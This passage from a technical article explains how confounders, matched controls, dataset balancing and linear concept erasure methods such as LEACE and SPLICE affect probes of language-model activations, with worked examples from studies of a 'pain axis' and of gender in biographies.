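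Correlations alone aren't enough to determine a covariate's role. The order of events can rule out some causal graphs, as it does for prompt length here, and knowledge of how people wrote and collected the texts can rule out others. An experiment is more direct. For example, lengthening a statement without adding conditions would change its difficulty if length causes difficulty, but not if the causation runs only from difficulty to length.

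### Length and source in each role

Length and source can each take any of these roles. In the table, the target property is the quality of an answer, and the activations are those a model computes while reading that answer. A proxy here is a variable that reflects the target property but doesn't need to affect the activations itself.

| Role | Length of the answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
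| Confounder | Longer answers contain more statements and so more chances to make a mistake. The activations also encode length. | An expert forum attracts better writers, and its page format leaves traces in the text that the activations encode. |
| Mediator | Better answers explain more, which takes more words, and the activations encode length. | A curated site republishes good answers in its own format, and the activations encode the format. |
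| Collider | Good explanations and needless repetition both make answers longer. Among answers of equal length, the better ones repeat themselves less. | A site accepts answers that are either very good or very funny. Among the answers it accepts, the better ones tend to be less funny. |
| Proxy | Good answers show their working. The activations respond to the working, and length is a rough measure of how much there is. | One archive holds only answers that experts have marked as correct, so its name is almost a label for correctness. |

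Removing a covariate helps when it is a confounder. When length or source is a mediator or proxy, removing it can also remove some of the quality signal. When the covariate is a collider, removing it can make a feature that detects repetition or humor look like a detector of bad answers.

A covariate can play several of these roles in the same dataset. Longer answers may contain more mistakes, while careful writers may also explain more, so length is both a confounder and a proxy for quality. Both scores are then biased, as in Rosenbaum's case, because the raw score includes some bias from length and the controlled score has lost some of the real difference in quality. Dividing the gap between them into artefact and signal requires an assumption about how strong each process is.

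### Does "cause" make sense for activations?

One could object that these graphs don't suit a language model, because the network computes its activations from the whole text. Nobody can change a text's length without changing its words, so it's unclear what it would mean for length alone to affect an activation.

Many of the uncertain arrows in the causal graph lie outside the network. For example, whether harder problems need longer statements depends on how people write problems. The effect of the text on the activations is comparatively easy to study, because a researcher can edit the text and run the model again. The graphs can also help someone who only wants to know what a probe can predict. *Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) gives graphical rules for when adjustment changes a dependence, and these rules apply "whether that dependence is causal or purely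 predictive".

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) divides a text into three parts by their causal relation to the label and the nuisance variable. One part is unaffected by the nuisance variable, another has no effect on the label, and the third is affected by the nuisance variable and also affects the label. The researcher does not have to say which words belong to which part. In one example, the task is to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful, and the nuisance variable is the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful, so the detail belongs to the third part. Sentiment and helpfulness may also correlate because product type confounds them, for example if people who review books are more positive and their readers vote more generously.

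A predictor is counterfactually invariant if changing the nuisance variable, while holding fixed everything it doesn't affect, would leave the predictor's output unchanged. Researchers can't confirm this from ordinary data, because each text exists in only one version. But they can check for statistical patterns that invariance implies, which depend on the direction of causation. If the text affects the label, as with helpfulness votes, and the nuisance variable and label are confounded, the predictions should be independent of the nuisance variable overall. If the label affects the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the predictions should be independent of the nuisance variable among texts with the same label.

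Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions by fine-tuning the language model BERT with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one experiment, the label was a clothing review's star rating, which affects the text. They altered "the" and "a" in the reviews to carry a meaningless signal that correlated with the rating. With the penalty applied within each rating, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of the predictions. With the overall penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment where the label affects the text, the model predicted whether a product was tagged as clothing, and the overall penalty made it more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

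These results matter for residualization because regressing length out of all the examples together imposes a weak form of the overall condition, requiring only zero correlation with length rather than independence from it. That may be the wrong condition if the target property affects the text, as difficulty affects a problem statement.

Requiring invariance can amount to overcontrol. An invariant predictor of helpfulness cannot use the detail that enthusiasm produces, even though detail makes reviews more helpful. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor leaves out this part of the text even when it would be useful in every setting. Their method also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the nuisance variable is statistically independent of it. If the two share a cause, the method discards more information than necessary.

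### Irrelevant and necessary features

Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation in language data spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts the view that any correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious with the causal view, in which only correlations with no direct causal explanation are spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish further between features using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change an example's label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would give a particular label to an example that had a different one.

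A director's name in a film review has low probabilities of both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the word "not" can be necessary for recognizing a contradiction but is not sufficient. Suppose the first sentence describes a sum that grows over time and the second contains the words "will not grow". Without the "not", nobody could tell that the sentences contradict each other, but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. The word can also be confounded with the label, because the people who wrote the examples often created contradictions by negating the first sentence.

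Joshi and colleagues mention text length as another feature their framework could cover. Its probability of necessity would depend on how the text gets shorter. Cutting the background story from a contest problem may leave its difficulty unchanged, while cutting a condition may make it a different problem. This part of the objection about causes remains valid, because "the effect of length" is undefined until the researcher specifies the edit.

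Different ways of holding a feature constant can also give different results. Joshi and colleagues tested whether the language model RoBERTa-large relies on word overlap when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used two sets of high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of the pairs from its usual benchmark but only 56.2% of those from a specially written test set, which also contained grammatical constructions that were rare in the model's training data.

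Removing a necessary feature can hurt a model's performance even if the feature doesn't correlate with the label. One of their artificial tasks uses sequences of ten numbers. The label is 1 if either the first two numbers are identical or the number 2 appears somewhere, but not both. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the other, the presence of a 2 is uncorrelated with the label, but a model that doesn't know whether there is a 2 can only guess. The earlier rule that removal takes away a share ρ² of the signal's variance does not cover this case, because it assumes that the signal is a single variable and that the effects are additive.

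To test this on real language, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on inference data balanced so that the label was independent of word overlap, then used a concept-erasure method to remove overlap from the model's representations. Once a probe could no longer detect overlap well, accuracy had fallen sharply on the most affected group, high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. When they did the same with exclamation marks they had added to the text, accuracy hardly changed. The comparison supports their distinction, but erasing word overlap could also have removed many other properties of a sentence pair that vary with it, whereas the added exclamation marks had little connection with the rest of the sentence.

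## Do matched controls avoid the problem?

Matched controls can bias a comparison as much as regression can, even though they leave the activations unchanged, unlike regression or erasure. Choosing examples for their length also changes what else they have in common.

### Matching by selection

The simplest way to match examples is to pair each positive example with a negative one that has the same value of a covariate such as length, and drop any example without a partner. Regressing out length removes more of the signal the more strongly length correlates with the target property. Exact pairing reduces that correlation to zero in the selected examples, so the two share no variance for the regression to remove.

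*Matching in epidemiology as a paradigm for twin research* explains that *matching* means different things in experiments and in observational studies. In an experiment, random assignment makes the comparison valid, and pairing only makes the estimate more precise. In an observational study, which lacks random assignment, matching has to rule out other explanations, such as a difference in age. Random assignment balances every trait on average, including unmeasured ones, while matching balances the traits the researcher matches on and can make others less balanced.

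### Meehl's argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out this objection in a 1970 essay, "Nuisance variables and the ex post facto design". An ex post facto study compares groups that formed without the researcher's involvement, such as people who finished high school and people who left early. Meehl argued that matching such groups on one variable systematically unmatches them on others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

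1. The two groups have different averages on the nuisance variable. Otherwise there would be no need to match.
2. Members of the same group also differ on the nuisance variable, and they do so for reasons, so it correlates with other traits within each group.
3. Because the averages differ, a matched pair must contain a member who is unusual for at least one of the groups.
4. Members who are unusual on the nuisance variable tend to be unusual on its correlates too.
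5. The matched groups can therefore differ on those correlates even if the full groups do not.

Suppose easy programming problems average 100 words and hard ones 200, with a standard deviation of 50 words in each group. A pair matched at 150 words contains an easy problem one standard deviation above its group's average length and a hard problem one standard deviation below its group's average.

Suppose also that the amount of background story in a problem correlates at 0.5 with length within each group. On average, the matched easy problems will then have half a standard deviation more story than other easy problems, and the matched hard problems half a standard deviation less than other hard problems. If easy and hard problems have the same amount of story overall, matching creates a one-standard-deviation gap in story between the matched groups. A feature of the activations that responds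 only to story would then seem to detect easy problems.

Matching at a different length gives the same result. At 200 words, the easy problem is two standard deviations above its group's average length and the hard problem is at its group's average, so the expected gap in story is again one standard deviation.

Whether this is harmful depends on the gap before matching. If hard problems originally had one standard deviation more story, matching on length would remove that gap completely. In general, matching subtracts one standard deviation from the original gap, and a linear regression of story on difficulty and length gives the same reduced gap. Length is a collider if difficulty and story both make statements longer, and matching on a collider is no safer than adjusting for it.

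Matching therefore requires the same causal knowledge as regression. Meehl returned to this problem in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), which lists nuisance variables among the features that make human psychology hard to study scientifically. Researchers can manipulate some variables, hold others constant and treat others as random noise, but many have systematic effects and are themselves affected by other variables, so "we cannot always ascertain the direction of the causal arrow". Text length likewise affects other variables and is affected by them.

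### Inexact and unrepresentative matches

Breaugh and Arnold (2007), in *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*, simulated systematic unmatching and two further limitations of matched groups. One is that the results may not generalize. If the lengths in the example are normally distributed and the groups are equally large, at most 32% of the problems in each group can be paired with a problem of the same length in the other. A probe's score on those pairs reflects its performance on long easy problems and short hard ones, and excludes the other two thirds of the data.

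The other limitation is regression toward different means, which leaves part of the confound in place when the researcher matches on an imperfect measure. Suppose two contest sites have average difficulty ratings of 1,200 and 1,800, and the ratings on each site have a reliability of 0.8. A researcher pairs problems rated 1,500. On the easier site, some of those ratings are high by luck, and the expected true difficulty is 1,200 + 0.8 × 300, or 1,440. On the harder site it is 1,560. The paired problems therefore still differ by an expected 120 points, compared with the original gap of 600. Breaugh and Arnold warn that this effect can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. It applies to matching on estimates of difficulty, topic or quality, but not on word counts, which contain no such error.

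Pairs are also rarely exact. In the length example, more hard problems are slightly longer than a 150-word easy problem than slightly shorter, so its nearest partner will usually be a little longer. According to Bräuer, in *Balanced, Yet Still Biased*, these mismatches are ubiquitous and shrink only slowly as the sample grows. They usually bias the estimate when the outcome is a nonlinear function of the covariates, and the conventional checks for balance generally fail.

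### Overmatching

Epidemiologists call it overmatching when a study matches on a variable it should have left alone. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, and counts how many in each group had some earlier exposure. Suppose a study of smoking and lung cancer matches each patient to a healthy person who is equally likely to carry a cigarette lighter. In most pairs, both people smoke or neither does. The usual matched estimate uses only the pairs in which one person smokes and the other doesn't, so the study loses most of its data.

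Matching on a consequence of the exposure does more damage, because it can bias the estimate. Pairing babies who died with survivors of the same birth weight would remove part of the effect of smoking in pregnancy, just as adjusting for birth weight does. A researcher can undo the adjustment by rerunning the regression without birth weight, but can't recover the total effect from data that include only matched babies.

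Whether a probing study overmatches depends on its target property. The correctness probe that Campos and colleagues placed at the end of the prompt fell to near chance when they compared candidate programs for the same problem. This comparison is the right test if the target is whether a particular program is correct, and the probe fails it. But if the target is how likely the model is to solve the problem, holding the problem constant removes the entire signal.

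### Minimal pairs

A researcher can also write the comparison example instead of searching for one. This produces a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one respect, such as a contest problem with and without an extra paragraph of story. Meehl's argument doesn't apply, because the researcher doesn't have to match an unusually long easy problem with an unusually short hard one. The pair is also a small experiment, since the researcher knows exactly what changed.

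Researchers build matched pairs by changing words, but the target property is usually something the words express. If one sentence says that a knife slices a finger and its partner says that a knife slices a loaf, a probe can separate them by detecting either pain or the word "finger". Adding pairs with different words helps only if the new words don't share associations of their own. If writers habitually create contradictions by adding "not", every such pair differs in the presence of "not" as well as in meaning.

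### Dataset balancing

Balancing applies matching to a whole dataset. The researcher drops, reweights or adds examples until the covariate no longer predicts the label. In language data, the covariate is often a single word, and researchers disagree about how many words to balance.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner et al., 2021) argues for balancing every simple feature, such as a single word, across the labels. If a task is meant to test whether a model understands language, no word on its own should reveal anything about the answer, because its contribution depends on the rest of the text. The paper calls such tasks competency problems and counts every correlation between a simple feature and the label as spurious. For example, "amazing" may appear mostly in positive film reviews, but a model that relies on the word alone would misread "far from amazing".

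Whether a word fails the standard in *Competency Problems* depends partly on the size of the dataset. If a word appears in 100 examples and 60 of them are labelled positive, the excess over an even split is two standard errors. If it appears in 1,000 examples with the same share of positive labels, the excess is more than six standard errors. The paper accordingly finds many fewer artefacts in a 24% sample of one dataset than in the whole. It recommends preventing the correlations during data collection, for example by giving writers pictures instead of text as prompts, or randomly chosen words to include.

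Schwartz and Stanovsky reply in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that no amount of balancing is right, because too little leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal. For example, the phrase "not good" still predicts a negative review after a researcher balances "not" and "good" separately. The researcher could then balance every pair of words, then every triple, but once no combination of words predicts the label, a model has nothing left to learn from. Some of the discarded correlations are also knowledge that helps a reader understand reviews, such as the fact that people mostly use "amazing" as praise.

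In a probing study, a dataset balanced on words gives a fairer test of whether the activations represent something beyond individual words. But the balanced score can underestimate how well a probe will detect bad answers in ordinary use, because ordinary text contains the correlations that balancing removed.

Balancing also discards data. *When More is Less* (2023) combined data from two hospitals that had different rates of a disease, which lets a model predict the disease by recognizing the hospital. Equalizing the rates often, but not always, improved accuracy on the worst-performing group. It helped more consistently when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size, so some of the failures came from having fewer examples.

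### Subtracting controls from a "pain axis"

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) used careful matched controls to look for a direction in language models' activation space that represents pain as distinct from fear, sadness and general unpleasantness. Their results show how much a conclusion can depend on such controls. They define pain as a typically aversive state with certain effects on behavior, which includes grief and humiliation as well as bodily pain, and they don't claim that models feel anything.

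The main dataset, S2, has 200 first-person sentences in ten categories of 20. Five categories describe physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain. The other five are controls that each share something with pain. They cover fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the activation comes from that point. A second dataset, S1, is closer to minimal pairs because only one or two key words change within a fixed template.

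The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for all the controls. Tagliabue and colleagues then remove the directions that account for half the variance among the controls. In 25 open-weight models, the resulting direction separates held-out pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on S2 and 0.85 to 0.94 on S1.

To test whether the direction is specific to pain, they measured its cosine similarity with other directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine with fear was only 0.12. But they computed the fear direction by subtracting neutral sentences, and the pain direction by subtracting a pool that included the fear sentences. The second subtraction therefore removed part of what pain shares with fear before they measured the overlap.

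A toy calculation shows the size of this effect. Measured from neutral, let pain be n + u and fear be n + w, where n is a shared unpleasantness, u and w are specific to each, and all three are at right angles with length 1. The cosine between pain and fear is then 0.5. Let the other two negative controls also consist of n plus a specific part, and let bodily sensation be a separate direction of length 1. The average of the five controls contains 0.6n and 0.2w, so subtracting it from pain leaves 0.4n + u − 0.2w, plus small amounts of the other controls. The cosine of this vector with fear is 0.12, which matches the published figure only by coincidence. Subtracting only the fear sentences would have given a cosine of −0.5, even though pain and fear are the same in all three cases.

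Tagliabue and colleagues report the same dependence in their own revision, where they rebuild the directions in two other ways. The table shows the average cosines across models.

| How the directions are built | S2 pain and fear | S2 pain and negative emotion | S2 pain and S1 pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain minus pooled controls, others minus neutral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| All minus neutral | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
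| All minus pooled controls | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

With the neutral baseline, pain is closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear is (0.66). The revised paper therefore says that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, and claims only that what remains after removing that component is distinct. This is a fair description of the evidence. If unpleasantness is part of pain, as the study's definition suggests, subtracting unpleasant controls is overcontrol for a researcher who wants the whole representation of pain. The subtraction is appropriate for a researcher who wants only what distinguishes pain from fear, but a low cosine with fear is then largely a result of the method.

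Comparing a direction with emotions missing from the control pool can help show what the subtraction removed. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that the pain direction in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a cosine of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. It would be strange for pain to resemble joy more than anger. A likely explanation is that the controls included many angry sentences and no joyful ones, so the subtraction removed what pain shares with anger and left some of what it shares with joy, perhaps emotional intensity.

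### Word vectors pass the same test

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the pain analysis without a language model. Static word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each sentence by the average of its words' vectors, which discards their order, and built the pain direction by the original recipe. (He applied the same baseline to published probes for places and dates.)

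| Input to the test | Held-out AUC, S2 | Held-out AUC, S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Averaged static vectors | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Activations of 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

The matched controls did not remove the difference in vocabulary. "The knife slices into my finger" and "The footsteps behind me get closer" have the same form and a similar tone, but their words usually occur in different contexts. S1's stricter template lowers the static vectors' score, but it is still not close to chance. Static vectors also reproduce the pattern of cosines under all three ways of building the directions, so a language model isn't needed to produce the small pain-specific remainder either.

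Barenholtz found a similar weakness in a different kind of written control. A study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 used stories that could not name the emotion or use a direct synonym. In stories that a replication generated from the same prompt, averaged word vectors still separated each of twelve emotions from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. The rule excludes the word "desperate" but allows events that suggest desperation, such as an arrest, a lost job or a wife leaving.

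These scores show that a high AUC against matched controls is weak evidence that a model represents pain, because a method with no access to context can score fairly close to it. They don't show that the language models rely on the same word associations. The models did better on both datasets, and every model's pain direction separated pain from intense positive experiences, while the static S2 direction reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. Barenholtz acknowledges these advantages and treats the static scores as a lower bound on what word associations can support.

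The October 2026 version of *The Pain Axis* includes its own static-vector test, with nearly the same separation (0.84 to 0.88). Tagliabue and colleagues accept this result and look for properties that the word vectors lack. In the language models, the S1 and S2 pain directions have a cosine similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the word vectors. The language models' scores on the pain axis also depend on who is being harmed. Across 420 short conversations, those with insults, gaslighting or other harm aimed at the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than those in which the user was suffering. For the four sets of word vectors, this gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

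This is better evidence than the original separation, because words about suffering appear on both sides of the comparison. Tagliabue and colleagues' test supports the claim that averages of fixed word vectors can't account for these properties. They conclude more broadly that statistical correlations between words alone can't account for them. But a language model also learns how a word's associations change with context, which fixed vectors don't capture.

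Their most direct control is close to a minimal pair. They rewrote 60 conversations so that the user aimed the same abuse at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The pain axis lost about half of its rise above neutral conversations, while the scores for fear and negative emotion fell much less. The wording barely changes, so it can't explain the drop. But a user who berates themselves may also seem to be suffering, and user suffering lowers the pain axis on its own, so the drop may not come only from the change of target.

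## What does linear concept erasure remove, and can it spare a correlated concept?

A fitted concept eraser is a function that edits the activations. Unlike regression and matching, it doesn't need the covariate's value for each example. How much of a correlated property it removes along with the covariate depends on how the activations encode both.

### Four linear erasers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which dates from 2020, works in rounds:

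1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove all variation along the classifier's weight vector.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none can beat a constant guess.

INLP can remove far more than it needs to. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. One reason is that a classifier's weights also compensate for noise that the dimensions share, so they don't point exactly along the difference between the categories. Removing variation along the weights therefore leaves part of that difference in place and removes something else. *LEACE* reports that Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in theory and in experiments that INLP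 needlessly damages useful parts of the activations orthogonal to the concept.

Mean projection takes a single step for a yes-or-no concept. It averages the activations of examples with the concept and of examples without it, then removes all variation along the difference between the two averages.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends this to concepts with several categories or numerical values. It computes the cross-covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every activation dimension with every concept variable. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the activation directions that covary with the concept, and SAL removes the strongest of them. A yes-or-no concept has only one such direction, so in that case SAL is identical to mean projection.

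LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes all the directions that covary with the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Erasing part of speech from BERT with LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

### Linear guardedness

Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, a family of penalties for wrong predictions that includes squared error and the logistic loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent for a concept with categories:

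- The activations linearly guard the concept.
- Every category has the same mean activation.
- Every activation dimension has zero covariance with every category label.

To see why equal means are enough, suppose we average a linear probe's predictions within each category. With a convex loss, this never increases the expected loss. Because the probe is linear, each average is the probe's prediction at that category's mean activation. If all the categories share one mean, the averaged probe gives every example the same prediction, so some constant guess does at least as well as the original probe. Conversely, if the means differed, a probe could beat the best constant guess by giving a little weight to the difference. The third condition restates the second, because the covariance between a dimension and a category label is the category's frequency times the gap between the category's mean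 and the overall mean on that dimension.

For a numerical concept such as length, zero covariance rules out a useful linear predictor only under squared-error loss. Guardedness is also exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained on that data after LEACE has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the score doesn't show whether the concept has been erased from new examples.

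### How LEACE makes the smallest edit

Consider erasers of the form Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. Such an eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when P maps every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero. The directions that P maps to zero are called its kernel. Fixing the kernel settles what the eraser eliminates, but it doesn't settle what the remaining activations look like. LEACE uses this freedom to minimize the average squared change. Its formula is

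r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, W is a whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Q is an orthogonal projection. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activations, which rescales them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two dimensions correlate.
2. Project the result onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept.
3. Unwhiten this projection and subtract it from the original activation.

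Whitening matters because directions at right angles in the original space can still be correlated. In the whitened space, directions are at right angles exactly when they are uncorrelated, so the projection separates the part that covaries with the concept from everything uncorrelated with it.

Belrose and colleagues give an example in which x₁ and Z are each +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and x₂ = x₁ + Z. Only x₂ covaries with Z. An orthogonal projection such as SAL's sets x₂ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets x₂ equal to x₁, which keeps the part of x₂ that is independent of Z and halves the change to 1.

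The drawback of this flexibility is that LEACE can make some activations larger, which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, the activations in some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers, and they had to blend in SAL's projection to prevent this.

If the activations are already white and have mean zero, whitening changes nothing. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is then the same as erasing the concept with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or remove from activations to change a model's behavior.

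### With labels, the smallest edit is a regression residual

LEACE makes the smallest edit among functions of the activation alone. If the researcher also has the concept's value for every example, a smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues call it Oracle LEACE:

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁻¹ (Z − mean of Z)

Here Σ_xz is the cross-covariance of the activations with the concept, and Σ_zz is the covariance matrix of the concept variables. The formula gives the ordinary regression residual, shifted as before to keep the original mean. Di Cicco's residualization on prompt length was therefore Oracle LEACE apart from the shift.

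EleutherAI shows that, for a yes-or-no concept, the formula moves every activation in a group by the same amount, so that the group's mean equals the overall mean. If the groups are equally large, each moves by half the difference between their means. Because the edit depends on the label, it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear probe to extract.

The two erasers differ most when there is only one activation dimension. In the earlier worked example, x was difficulty S plus noise, and statement length Z correlated with difficulty at 0.6. The covariance of x with Z is also 0.6. LEACE can only rescale x around its mean, and the only scale factor that makes this covariance zero is zero, so every activation becomes the mean. The residual x − 0.6Z has a variance of 1.64, compared with 2 for x, and still correlates with difficulty at 0.50.

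LEACE would still reduce x to a constant if x's covariance with the concept were only 0.01. The same happens in higher dimensions if the concept has as many independent components as the activations. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher erases one whole embedding from another, and exact LEACE maps everything to zero even though the covariances between the embeddings are small.

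### The cost to a correlated target

Length is a single number, so erasing it from 2,560 dimensions removes only one direction. How much that hurts depends on how much the target property relies on the same direction. For one scalar concept, the answer is exact. Let ŷ and ẑ be the best linear predictions of the target y and the concept Z from the activations. The variance of ŷ is the target's linearly decodable variance, and LEACE removes a share of it equal to the squared correlation between ŷ and ẑ. The derivation is short:

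1. Whiten the activations and call the result u. Let v_y be the vector of covariances between u and the target, and v_z the same for the concept.
2. Since the dimensions of u don't correlate, the best linear predictions are simply ŷ = v_y · u and ẑ = v_z · u. The variance of ŷ is |v_y|², and the covariance of ŷ and ẑ is v_y · v_z.
3. The correlation between ŷ and ẑ is therefore the cosine of the angle between v_y and v_z.
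4. LEACE removes the part of u along v_z. This leaves the part of v_y at right angles to v_z, which has a squared length of |v_y|²(1 − cos²).
5. Unwhitening is reversible, so a newly fitted probe can recover exactly this much of the target's variance.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) use the same squared cosine, which they call predictive overlap, to measure how much two concepts share their directions.

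This result uses the squared correlation between what a linear probe can recover of difficulty and what it can recover of length. This can be much higher than the ρ² in the earlier analysis of regression, where ρ was the correlation between difficulty and length themselves. As an example, we add a second activation dimension, x₂, equal to length plus noise, to the original one, x₁. Difficulty and length still correlate at 0.6. The table shows the share of the variance in difficulty that a linear probe can explain.

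| Noise variance in x₂ | Before erasure | After LEACE | After regressing out length | Share of decodable variance LEACE removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 84% |
| No second dimension | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

If x₂ equals length exactly, LEACE and regression leave the same amount of difficulty. As x₂ gets noisier, LEACE removes more difficulty because it relies more on x₁, where length appears only as a correlate of difficulty. INLP with least-squares probes would leave nothing in each of the first three rows, because its first round leaves one dimension that still correlates with length and its second round removes that dimension too.

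Erasing a covariate may therefore weaken the target signal substantially, even if a probe can barely detect the covariate. If the activations don't represent length separately, the weak traces of it that an eraser finds may belong mostly to the target property. For the same reason, we can't use the small drop that Di Cicco saw after regression to predict the drop LEACE would have caused on the same activations.

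### Erasing gender from biographies

Bias in Bios is a dataset of short biographies labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last-layer representation of each biography, after which linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. They then tested how accurately and fairly a linear classifier could still predict profession. To measure fairness, they compared the shares of women and men in each profession that the classifier identified correctly, then combined the differences into one gap.

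| | Accuracy for profession | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The two-point loss in accuracy is small, but the last row changes the interpretation of the fairness gain. Refitting the classifier recovered some accuracy but left only about a third of the original reduction in the gender gap, even though gender remained linearly undetectable throughout.

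A gender gap can remain under linear guardedness. Guardedness makes a classifier's average score for "nurse" equal for women and men across the whole dataset. The gender gap compares only women and men who are nurses, and guardedness doesn't require equality within that group.

### Erasing a concept overall or within each label

He and colleagues prove that the two kinds of equality conflict. Suppose that 80% of answers from an expert forum are correct, compared with 20% of those from elsewhere, and that a feature of the activations averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, whatever their source. The feature then averages 0.8 for forum answers and 0.2 for the rest, so it predicts the source.

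A researcher who wants to erase the source can either remove the feature's response to correctness or lower the feature by 0.6 for forum answers relative to the others. The second option makes the overall averages equal, but the source is then detectable among correct answers because the forum's correct answers score lower. The same argument works for any two associated yes-or-no variables. If the activations keep any linear signal about the target, the concept can't be linearly guarded both overall and within each target label.

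In this example, correctness alone predicts an answer's source with an AUC of 0.8. He and colleagues call this imputation and distinguish it from the information about the source that the activations add once the target is known. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the difference between the concept's groups within each target label. It would leave the example's feature unchanged, because the feature carries no information about the source beyond correctness. This resembles the condition that Veitch and colleagues recommend when the label affects the text.

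He and colleagues tested both erasers on chest X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After ordinary LEACE, an attacker who saw only the activations predicted the tube less well than was possible from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The task-conditional version recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost to LEACE, and left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

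In a probing study, the choice between these erasers depends on whether the variable being erased is a confounder or a consequence, as discussed earlier. If the forum's answers are correct more often for reasons unrelated to what the probe should detect, preserving the association between source and correctness leaves a confound. If source is partly a sign of correctness, overall erasure is overcontrol because it removes some of the signal the probe should detect.

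### Protecting a chosen target with SPLICE

Since LEACE doesn't use the target's labels, it can't try to protect the target. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add this protection with a method called SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE. It imposes two constraints on the matrix P:

PΣ_xz = 0

PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The first line is the condition for linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen target y unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. A solution exists unless the concept and the target covary with the activations along the same direction.

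SPLICE and LEACE differ more as the correlation between concept and target grows. Holstege and colleagues built versions of Bias in Bios with different correlations between being a professor and being male. When the two labels agreed for 90% of the biographies, LEACE preserved 7% of the squared covariance between the activations and the professor label, and SAL preserved 0.1%, while SPLICE preserves all of it by design.

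But this covariance isn't the same as information. Holstege and colleagues prove that refitting a linear model on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights) gives identical predictions for any two projections with the same kernel. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE have the same kernel when they erase the same concept. An invertible linear map connects their outputs, so the refitted weights can undo any difference.

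In the two-dimensional example, when the noise in x₂ has variance 1, every eraser in the table turns x₁ into a multiple of x₁ − 0.6x₂.

| Eraser | What x₁ becomes | Its covariance with difficulty | Variance in difficulty a refitted probe explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| SAL | 0.74 (x₁ − 0.6x₂) | 0.47 | 0.20 |
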